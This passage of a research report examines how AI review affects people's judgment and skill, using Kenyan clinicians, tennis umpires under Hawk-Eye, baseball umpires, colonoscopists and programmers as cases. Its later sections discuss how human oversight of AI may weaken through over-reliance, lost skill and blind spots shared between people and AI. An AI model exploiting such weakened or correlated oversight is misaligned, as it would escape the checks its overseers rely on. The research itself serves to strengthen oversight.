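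In Nigeria, health workers seem to have struggled to tell good AI advice from bad. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. They reported an AI error in 0.5 percent of visits, perhaps because reporting one meant writing an explanation. When they left the study, more than half agreed that the AI sometimes made errors.

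### Why clinicians ignored good advice

Penda's clinicians had practical reasons to distrust some of the AI tool's advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports the views of 42 Penda staff, 26 of them clinical officers, on the tool's first version. Clinicians lost confidence when the tool suggested drugs that were unavailable or outside the local protocol, as Agweyu and colleagues note in their safety study. In the survey after the 2025 rollout, one clinician said the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management". Another got red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient could not keep medicine down.

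Time probably mattered too. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and she finds the recommendations helpful only about half the time, though they are rarely wrong. A clinician with that experience could reasonably skim the alerts, but would sometimes miss an important one.

During the first month of the rollout, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Alerts did not yet appear reliably, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda's review found three safety incidents in the AI group in which following the tool's advice would probably have prevented or reduced harm. In three other incidents, the tool did not suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

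Unresolved alerts fell during the rollout, which showed that coaching can increase reliance. The randomized trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may be one reason clinicians fully followed so few alerts. But a clinic that rewards people for resolving alerts also gives them a reason to follow bad advice. To encourage appropriate reliance, it would have to review a sample of alerts, as the trial's experts did, and give clinicians credit for rejecting wrong advice as well as following good advice.

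## Tennis umpires under electronic review

The fall in initial red alerts at Penda suggests that people may change their work before a machine checks it, because they expect the check. In medicine, it is hard to tell whether such a change is an improvement, since physicians often disagree about the right decision. In tennis, the ball lands either in or out, so researchers can measure whether the prospect of correction makes umpires' line calls more accurate or just changes which mistakes they make.

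Leading tennis tournaments began using Hawk-Eye review in 2006. Six to ten cameras track the ball, and a computer reconstructs its path and landing point. A crew of up to ten umpires still makes every call first. A player can challenge a call, and a large screen then shows the reconstruction to the players, umpires and crowd. If it contradicts the call, the umpires have to accept it. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only when a challenge fails.

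### Comparing calls before and after review

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, used the introduction of Hawk-Eye as a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers determine who gets a treatment. Some tournaments ran the cameras before they allowed challenges, so the cameras recorded where balls landed when nobody could use the system to overrule an umpire. The study compares 109 men's singles matches from seven such tournaments to 589 matches from 28 tournaments that had review, all played between 2005 and 2008.

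The researchers treated Hawk-Eye's reading as the true landing point. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 millimeters, and a tennis ball is about 67 millimeters wide. It may therefore misjudge some of the closest balls, but this should affect both periods about equally.

The recordings show where each ball bounced and who won the point, but not what the umpires called, so the researchers inferred the calls from the play. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the umpires must have wrongly called it in. If every shot landed in and the last player to hit the ball lost the point, the umpires must have wrongly called the last shot out. A successful challenge hides the original mistake, so the researchers also matched the recordings to a separate list of challenges. When they checked their method against match videos, it had linked 143 of 144 challenges to a point, and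 136 of those to the right one.

### More balls called in

Before review, umpires were wrong on 13.9 percent of balls that landed within 100 millimeters of a line and 32.9 percent of those within 20 millimeters. The table shows how their original calls changed once players could challenge them.

| Original calls by the umpires | Change with review (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mistakes on all balls within 100 mm of a line | −1.1 |
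| "In" calls on balls within 20 mm of a line | +6.2 |
| Mistakes on balls up to 20 mm out | +8.6 |
| Mistakes on balls up to 20 mm in | −4.1 |
| Mistakes on balls 20 to 40 mm in | −7.7 |
| Mistakes on serves within 20 mm of a line | +7.3 |

The first row shows the study's best-known result, a fall of about 8 percent in the mistake rate. But the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. In the latest version of the paper, *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (November 2026), Almog and colleagues conclude only that average accuracy did not decline. This is still evidence against the fear that people become careless when they know a machine will catch their mistakes.

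The clearer change was in the kind of mistake umpires made. They called about 49 percent of the closest balls in before electronic review was introduced and about 55 percent afterwards, although the share that actually landed in hardly changed. They made fewer mistakes on balls that were just in and more on balls that were just out.

On close serves, this shift raised the mistake rate by 22.9 percent, from about 32 to 39 percent. Umpires know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land, so they were probably already concentrating as hard as they could. If they were also making as few mistakes as their eyesight allowed, leaning toward "in" could only add mistakes. On other shots, where attention wanders more easily, an earlier version of the paper found that mistakes within 100 millimeters of a line fell by about 17 percent.

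The evidence for the shift is reasonably good but not conclusive. A leading official told the researchers that the pool of umpires and the instructions to line judges had stayed the same. However, the matches without review came from only seven tournaments and may have differed from the others in ways besides review. When the researchers compared only events they had observed both with and without review, the main measure of the shift fell from 14.5 to 10.2 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152).

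### Why a wrong "out" call became worse

Hawk-Eye made wrongly calling a ball out more awkward for umpires than wrongly calling it in. After a wrong "in" call, play continues, and a successful challenge correctly gives the point to the challenger. A wrong "out" call stops a point that should have gone on, and no review can restart it from the same position. The umpire then has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either replay the point or award it to the challenger, which often leaves one of the players furious.

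An umpire who is unsure can avoid this scene by calling the ball in. The official said nobody had told umpires to do this, so they seem to have responded to the review rules on their own.

Earlier versions of the paper used a model of rational inattention to try to estimate how much umpires dislike being overruled. The model assumes that attention takes effort, so people concentrate only as much as the stakes justify and accept some mistakes. An umpire starts with a belief about how likely a ball is to be in, gets an imperfect impression of where it landed, updates the belief and makes the call with the higher expected payoff. A correct call is worth 1 and a mistake that stands is worth 0. A mistake that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth 1 + c, where c is the penalty for being caught. If c is 0, the umpire cares only that the final result is right. If c is −1, being corrected is as bad as making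 a mistake that stands, and if c is below −1, it is worse.

The researchers used calls from before review to estimate how much effort attention took. Assuming this had not changed, they calculated which penalties would explain the calls umpires made under review. In one version, they estimated c, the penalty for an overturned call, at −1.37 for wrong "out" calls and −0.90 for wrong "in" calls, where an uncorrected mistake counts as −1. By this estimate, the penalty for an overturned "out" call was 37 percent larger than for an uncorrected one, while the penalty for an overturned "in" call was about the same as before. Players challenged only about 45 percent of wrong "out" calls, so the average penalty for making one rose by about 17 percent.

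These estimates are no longer a good guide to how strongly umpires felt. The abstract of the January 2024 version says that umpires came to care twice as much about wrong "out" calls, not 37 percent more, and the latest version drops the model and gives no estimate at all. The 37 percent figure also has an arithmetic problem. For balls that landed in, the model's formula is

cost of attention = 1 / ln(p / q)

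Here p is the chance that the ball was in when the umpires called it in (0.849), and q is the chance that it was in when they called it out (0.124). These values give 0.52, but the paper reports 0.58 and uses that number to calculate the penalty. The discrepancy does not affect the shift toward "in" calls, which does not depend on the model.

### Was the shift harmful?

The accuracy of final calls depends only partly on the umpires, because Hawk-Eye corrects many of their mistakes. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) that "final decisions are way better" with review.

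The umpires' response may have helped. In an illustration in the latest version, after players have used their challenges, it leaves about 1.57 fewer wrong "out" calls and 0.39 more wrong "in" calls per 100 calls. This is an improvement unless a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, which seems unlikely in tennis. In other kinds of work, one mistake can be far worse than the other, and an organization that tests only the machine's accuracy would not notice that its staff had started making more of the worse kind.

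### Expecting correction or reacting to it

Most umpires working under review had already seen Hawk-Eye overturn calls, so the comparison between periods cannot separate the effect of expecting correction from the effect of having learned from earlier corrections.

The latest version shows that corrections affected crews' later calls. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, the crew's later close calls in the same match shifted toward "in" by 11.5 percentage points more than after a failed challenge to an "out" call (p = 0.004). After an overturned "in" call, they shifted toward "out" by 6.7 points more than after a failed challenge, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The data cover whole crews, so the umpire who made the later call may not have been the one Hawk-Eye corrected.

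Reactions to past corrections may therefore explain part of the overall shift. To isolate the effect of anticipation, researchers would need to examine calls umpires made after learning about the new system but before it had overturned any calls. The comparison may also understate that effect, because some umpires may have felt watched even without challenges. During the testing period, television commentators could already see the replays and criticize umpires' mistakes.

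### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026. When a batter does not swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call, and a camera system makes the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. Players made 8,447 challenges in 2026, and 53.6 percent succeeded. For each successful challenge, the researchers restored the umpire's original call in their data.

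Their model separates where umpires place the edge of the zone from how consistently they apply it:

probability of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

The distance d is how far the pitch passed inside a fixed reference edge, in inches, and is negative if the pitch passed outside it. The umpire's own edge, where a pitch has a 50 percent chance of being called a strike, lies α inches outside the reference edge. The smaller σ is, the more sharply the umpire distinguishes between pitches on either side of his own edge. For the most common kind of fastball, σ was 0.82 inches in 2026, so a pitch one inch inside the umpire's edge had a 77 percent chance of a strike call. At the 2015–2025 average of 1.00 inches, the chance would have been 73 percent.

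This improvement in sharpness continued an existing trend, but umpires also moved the edge of their strike zone inward by more than the trend predicted, toward the zone that the cameras use. They called strikes on 25.0 percent of these fastballs just outside the zone, down from an average of 41.9 percent in earlier seasons. They called balls on 15.4 percent of pitches just inside the zone, almost the same as the earlier 15.3 percent. As in tennis, the evidence that umpires changed where they drew the line is clearer than the evidence that they saw the pitches better.

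After the system changed a single call from ball to strike, the edge of the umpire's strike zone moved outward for the rest of the game (p = 0.014), but the shift had disappeared by the start of the umpire's next game. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a smaller lasting effect.

The league also redefined the strike zone in 2026, which may have moved the edge instead of the prospect of review. The new zone runs from 27 to 53.5 percent of the batter's height, whereas the old one depended on the batter's stance. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here’s How* estimates that by late April the zone had shrunk by about 14 square inches for a six-foot batter, to 439. Umpires' original calls already showed the shrinkage, so successful challenges did not cause it. The league had expected the new definition to remove only about 6 square inches, but its estimate covered a single game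 situation and is not directly comparable.

A third possible cause is a new system for grading umpires, which had already led them to tighten the zone and call more balls before challenges began, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. All umpires came under the new definition and the challenge system at the same time, so Lee and colleagues could not separate their effects. Baseball therefore shows umpires moving toward a machine's standard, but it is weaker evidence than tennis that they did so to avoid being overruled.

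### What carries over to written work

Hawk-Eye probably has a stronger effect than most AI critics because its verdict is final, seen by thousands of people and almost always right. An author usually gets an AI critic's comments in private and can ignore them. The comments may also well be wrong, as many authors who used Google's Paper Assistant Tool reported. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply mainly where the reviewing system is highly accurate, because people can reasonably dispute a less reliable one.

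Authors also have more ways to respond than umpires, who must immediately call a ball in or out. An author can check a claim again, soften it or leave it out. If an AI critic objects to every bold claim but never to excessive caution, authors may learn to hedge everything to avoid objections, which would leave readers with less information. This would resemble umpires calling close balls in, but the tennis study can't show that authors do this.

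In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested how people write captions when they expect an AI system to judge them. They paid 208 people to caption 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a person would.

Participants who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters rather than 229, but spent less time on each, 85 seconds rather than 94. They were also nearly twice as likely to paste text from elsewhere. Among captions of the same length, both human and AI graders gave theirs lower grades, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation. Pasting does not explain the lower grades, because captions written with outside help tended to score higher.

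The lower grades do not mean that the captions were worse overall, since they were also longer. The experiment compared an AI judge with a human one but had no condition without a judge, and participants received grades rather than criticism they could use to revise. Still, participants wrote before seeing a verdict from either judge, so the differences must come from what they expected. They may have thought that an AI system would reward length, or felt less embarrassed about giving it careless work.

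## Skill after AI help is withdrawn: colonoscopy and programming

The tennis umpires knew that Hawk-Eye could overrule their calls, and they might have gone back to their old habits at a tournament without it. A loss of skill would be more serious, because it would remain after the machine was gone. To detect one, researchers need to measure how well people work without AI, before and after a period of using it, and compare the change with that of similar people who never had it:

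effect on unaided skill = (after − before, for people who used AI) − (after − before, for people who did not)

Suppose editors at one company find 60 of 100 planted errors before they get an AI critic, and 57 when they work without it a year later. If editors at a company without the AI critic improved from 60 to 66 over the same year, the estimated loss is 9 errors, because the first group dropped by 3 and missed an improvement of 6. If the second group had instead dropped to 54, perhaps because the later test was harder, the AI critic would seem to have helped.

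Researchers who randomly assign people to the two groups can often skip the first measurement, since the groups should start out about equally skilled, but they still need to test people working without AI. At Penda Health, for example, initial red alerts fell while the clinicians still had the tool and expected its checks, so the fall doesn't show how they would perform without it.

### Detection rates at four Polish clinics

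The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the patient. Like a second reader, it checks the same images as the doctor, but the doctor sees its marks before forming an independent view. An AI critic that comments on a finished draft leaves more of the initial work to the person.

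The clinics were in a trial that switched the system on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only routine diagnostic examinations: those from roughly the three months before the system arrived, and those done without AI in the three months afterwards. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the system arrived.

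| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived, examinations without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI. This was no higher than the rate before the system arrived, but it was about 3 points higher than the rate without AI in the later period, so comparing only the two later rates would make AI appear to improve detection. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that randomized trials have overstated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy, because doctors in these trials may perform worse without AI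 after using it on other patients.

Some later papers call the study randomized, probably because it drew on a randomized trial. But that trial randomized whether the system was on for each examination, not whether a doctor had been exposed to AI. The main result compares two periods and includes no clinics that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed between the periods could have caused the fall.

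### Other explanations for the fall

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The doctors were not necessarily busier overall, because these patients replaced people coming for screening. But the patients from the waiting lists may have differed from those the clinics saw before.

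*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and only 19 doctors took part. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the intestine while withdrawing the camera, so it cannot show whether they had started to hurry. The secondary outcomes also did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

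Known differences between patients probably do not explain the result. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still estimated 31 percent lower odds of finding an adenoma, almost the same as without the adjustment. Unrecorded differences are a bigger problem. For 37 percent of patients, the researchers did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

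The secondary outcomes are weak evidence against a loss of skill. Adenomas per examination fell by 20 percent, about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, but this measure varies so much between patients that the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed the same, but doctors found only about six per 100 examinations, so the data are compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half. If doctors did miss more adenomas, the additional missed ones may have been mostly lower-risk.

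The small number of doctors is a more serious weakness, because a few of them account for much of the result. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for just over 60 percent of the total fall. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest before AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results are followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed.

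They also argue that the 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, were unlikely to change for other reasons in so short a time. But their experience also makes it surprising that a few months of part-time AI use could erode their ability to recognize an adenoma. If the effect is real, a change in attention seems more likely. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance was partly responsible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

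In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favorable interpretation. They suggested that doctors who can leave spotting polyps to AI may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the intestine. They called this skill reallocation and said it becomes unsafe only if doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is absent or misleading. The Polish data can't be used to test this idea, because they don't measure how well the doctors did those other tasks.

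Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was hypothesis-generating and called for trials that address control conditions and changes over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, similarly concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harms are.

### Tests in Norway and Japan

The closest later test found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Every doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

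| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was withdrawn, their detection rate remained above the starting level, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower at the end than at the start (confidence interval: 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher). The Polish study estimated a 31 percent drop in the odds (confidence interval: 11 to 47 percent lower). The intervals overlap, and the studies counted different growths, so the Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one.

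Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. They tested doctors after AI was withdrawn, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A decline caused by reliance on AI might therefore be temporary. This would be only partly reassuring for people who regularly get AI criticism of their work. A programmer who gets AI reviews and also checks AI-written code alternates between work with and without help, much as the Polish doctors did.

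The Norwegian study may have found no decline for other reasons. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and on average about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it could not measure how much the others would have improved anyway. It also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

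*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline, although its doctors, like the Polish ones, worked both with and without AI during the same period. A Japanese center installed an AI system in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that alternating between working with and without AI is enough to cause a loss of skill. But this study also lacked a group that never had AI, and doctors may improve over three years for many reasons.

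In a letter about the same study, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors had found a larger number of serious growths without AI than with it, including about twice as many invasive cancers. They suggested that AI may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. Okumura's team replied that there were 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that unmeasured differences between patients were a more likely explanation. Because the cancers averaged about 2 centimeters across, the team thought AI would have made little difference to whether doctors saw them. If Henry and East are right, a doctor could keep a high detection rate and still become worse at finding the most serious growths.

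### Programmers learning a new tool

The colonoscopy studies examined whether trained doctors lost a skill they already had. People who use AI while learning may never acquire the skill. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call this never-skilling in *AI as Teammate*. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested for it in a randomized experiment with 52 programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*.

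The participants regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. One was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle errors caused by missing ones. Half the participants could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write complete, correct solutions. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible.

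Afterwards, all participants took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the main concepts, could read code that used the library, and could find errors in it. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills partly because people need them to supervise code written by AI. They didn't test code writing because small mistakes in wording and punctuation are easy to correct with an AI query or a web search.

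According to Anthropic, where Shen did the research on a fellowship, participants with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). Participants with AI took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

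The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that participants without AI became better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this finding is less reliable than the overall result. But the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, participants who used AI lost the most practice in a skill they would need to check an AI system's work.

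The assistant in the experiment answered questions and wrote code instead of reviewing finished work, so the experiment does not test inverted oversight. Programmers who write a complete draft before an AI critic reviews it still run into errors and fix some of them, so they would probably lose less practice.

The quiz also came immediately after a short session, so it does not show what participants would remember a month later or whether those who had used AI would catch up as they used Trio again. Participants were paid the same however well they did, and people who expect to need a skill at work may take more care to learn it. But Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with tools that write code without detailed requests, because some participants seemed to learn from thinking about what to ask. Such tools are now much more capable than the assistant in the experiment.

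### How participants used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants and sorted most of those with AI into six patterns of use.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
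| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and finished slightly sooner. The two top-scoring patterns both involved having AI write code, so this alone did not prevent learning. Participants who had AI write code and then asked it about the result worked much like those who simply delegated the tasks, except that they made sure they understood the solution.

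The people who repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code, the group most relevant to inverted oversight, had the lowest quiz scores and the longest times. If the AI caused this, getting corrections can teach people even less than getting complete solutions. But participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who understood little would write more faulty code, ask for more help with it, and do badly on the quiz even if the help had no effect on learning. The group also had only four people, so the result is best treated as a reason for another experiment, which could randomly assign programmers to receive comments on finished code, receive corrected code, or work alone.

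A study lasting months would also have to ensure that the group assigned to work without AI did not use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of participants in the no-AI group used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance. Enforcing the rule would be much harder over months, because most programmers now have AI tools at hand all day.

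### Unaided work after AI feedback

None of these studies tested professionals without AI after they had spent months receiving its criticism of their finished work. The Michigan essay trial is closer in one respect, because students wrote their own drafts and revised them after receiving feedback that AI had helped to write. The feedback improved their essays but, after adjustment, had no detectable effect on their later test scores.

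Studies of other kinds of AI help also suggest that doing better work with AI does not necessarily leave people more capable. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which AI improved how well people did writing tasks such as drafting a welcome email, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. In another study they cite, consultants without technical training could do more data analysis with AI, but not after they lost access to it. In both cases people failed to keep a gain, which is different from becoming worse than before.

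How people get help may matter as much as whether they get it. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), a paper on the training of open-source programmers, cites a study of high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. According to that study's title, generative AI "without guardrails can harm learning". An AI critic that points out a mistake and leaves the student to correct it has one such guardrail, at least if the student does not then ask for the answer.

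Research on older technologies has found both losses and gains in skill. Margondai and colleagues describe research finding that automation left airline pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. This is worrying for oversight, which depends on the same kind of judgment. But they also cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out what to calculate. An AI critic that takes over the search for flaws may leave the author with less of the difficult thinking, even though the author wrote the draft.

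Long-term records can show whether people's unaided performance keeps up with their performance when AI is available. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce any restriction on AI, so a strong record there may reflect the user's own skill or the AI's. Yao matched the users to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results fit the idea that the competitions' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. However, the users chose how to use AI, and those who wanted to compete without it had a strong reason to keep practising. A programmer who never has to work without AI has less reason to practise and may not notice if their skills decline.

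## Whether people reviewed by AI can still oversee AI

A programmer who has lost some skill at finding bugs is not necessarily worse at checking code written by AI. The fear that AI review weakens oversight depends on a series of claims: that people corrected by AI come to rely on it, search less for faults themselves, lose skill or never gain it, adopt the AI's idea of what counts as a fault, and then judge the AI's own work less well.

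Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for much of this chain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper is about people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. They add that the damage could compound, because developers train AI models on people's judgments, and weaker judgments would shape later models.

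No published study appears to have followed people through the whole chain. The table lists the closest evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Closest evidence | Did AI review the people's own work? |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on AI more after it corrects them | Clinicians in Kenya left fewer red alerts unresolved over time | Yes, but coaching could explain the change |
| They search less for themselves | Code reviewers concentrated on the lines the AI had commented on | No, the code was someone else's |
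| They lose skill or never gain it | Mixed results in colonoscopy, and lower quiz scores among programmers learning with AI | No, the AI helped during the task |
| They adopt the AI's standards | Baseball umpires moved their strike zones toward the cameras' zone | Yes, but a rule change could explain it |
| They judge AI's work less well | People checking AI-written text often follow an AI's wrong verdict | No, and the verdict was in front of them |

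The first claim is far from certain. In the later Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of red alerts, although experts considered more than nine in ten of them appropriate. People who ignore most of an AI critic's advice are unlikely to become dependent on it.

The second claim fits what people say about themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they checked AI's work less when the stakes were low, time was short or they trusted the AI. Some did this on purpose, while others noticed only afterwards. One started checking again after an AI cited a nonexistent article. Participants also said they had stayed busy in conversations with AI without really thinking about the content, so a person who replies to every AI comment may still not be checking any of them.

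A trial of the whole chain could randomly assign programmers to an AI critic, a human critic or no critic for six months. Before and after, all of them would review AI-written code without help. The code would contain known faults, including some of the kinds the AI critic usually misses. Programmers' oversight could get worse because they find fewer of those faults, even if the total number they find doesn't fall.

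### When people and AI miss the same faults

Suppose a program has 100 faults, of which an AI system misses 20 and a person misses 30. If their misses are independent, the person misses 30 percent of the AI's 20, so 6 faults escape both. But if the person has learned, from months of reading the AI's comments, to look for the same things as the AI, they might miss 80 percent of those 20, so 16 faults would escape both.

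| | Independent misses | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the AI misses | 20 | 20 |
| Faults the person misses | 30 | 30 |
| Faults both miss | 6 | 16 |
| Faults the person misses but the AI catches | 24 | 14 |
| AI misses that the person catches | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The person still finds 70 faults, so an ordinary test of skill would show no change. But more of those faults are now ones the AI also finds, so the person catches fewer of the faults that the AI misses.

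Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from research on software reliability that separates these effects:

chance that both fail = (first failure rate × second failure rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tend to fail on the same things. It is 0 in the first column and 0.10 in the second, since 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.16. Ghanem applies the formula to a builder that introduces a flaw and a checker who fails to notice it, as when a person oversees AI. If an AI system reviews its own code and fixes every flaw it recognizes, only the flaws it misses remain. The person in the example would catch 70 percent of these with independent judgment and 20 percent with shared blind spots.

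Ghanem proposes detecting the problem by dividing a checker's miss rate on the builder's flaws by the same checker's miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A person who misses 80 percent of the AI's flaws and 30 percent of other people's would score about 2.7.

A score above 1 would not prove that the AI had influenced the person, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Researchers would therefore have to measure the overlap before people start working with an AI critic and again later.

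People and AI already make many of the same errors on some tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with the model GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. The model answered 68.9 percent of the main test questions correctly, and the majority answer of a few people was correct on 49.9 percent. The majority answer was right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, compared with about 15.5 percent if their errors had been independent. If all these figures cover the same questions, the majority answer was wrong on about 71 percent of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 50 percent overall.

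The researchers had not exposed these people to AI criticism, so much of the overlap probably arose because the same questions were hard for both people and the model. Both did very badly on one set of expert questions, for example. Participants could also consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, which may have made their errors more like the model's.

Overlap can also be lower than chance would predict. If the person in the example specialized in the AI's weaknesses and missed only 10 percent of the faults the AI missed, 2 would escape both. AI criticism might help if it took over routine checks and left the person more time for the rest. Programmers on GitHub, for instance, often rejected AI comments because the AI lacked their knowledge of what the project was meant to do.

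### AI critics that help people check AI

AI criticism may help people oversee AI, because verifying a fault is usually easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using models much weaker than today's. They asked paid workers to find as many faults as possible in summaries of long texts. A model had written some of the summaries and people had written others, including some with a deliberately hidden flaw. For some summaries, the workers also saw eight model-written criticisms, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

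Workers with AI criticism found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent without it. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the criticisms valid with AI help and 73 percent without it. The workers found more real faults without a noticeable loss of accuracy, so they probably did not accept everything the model suggested. But they edited only about 15 percent of the AI criticisms they used, so some may have adopted correct criticisms without much checking.

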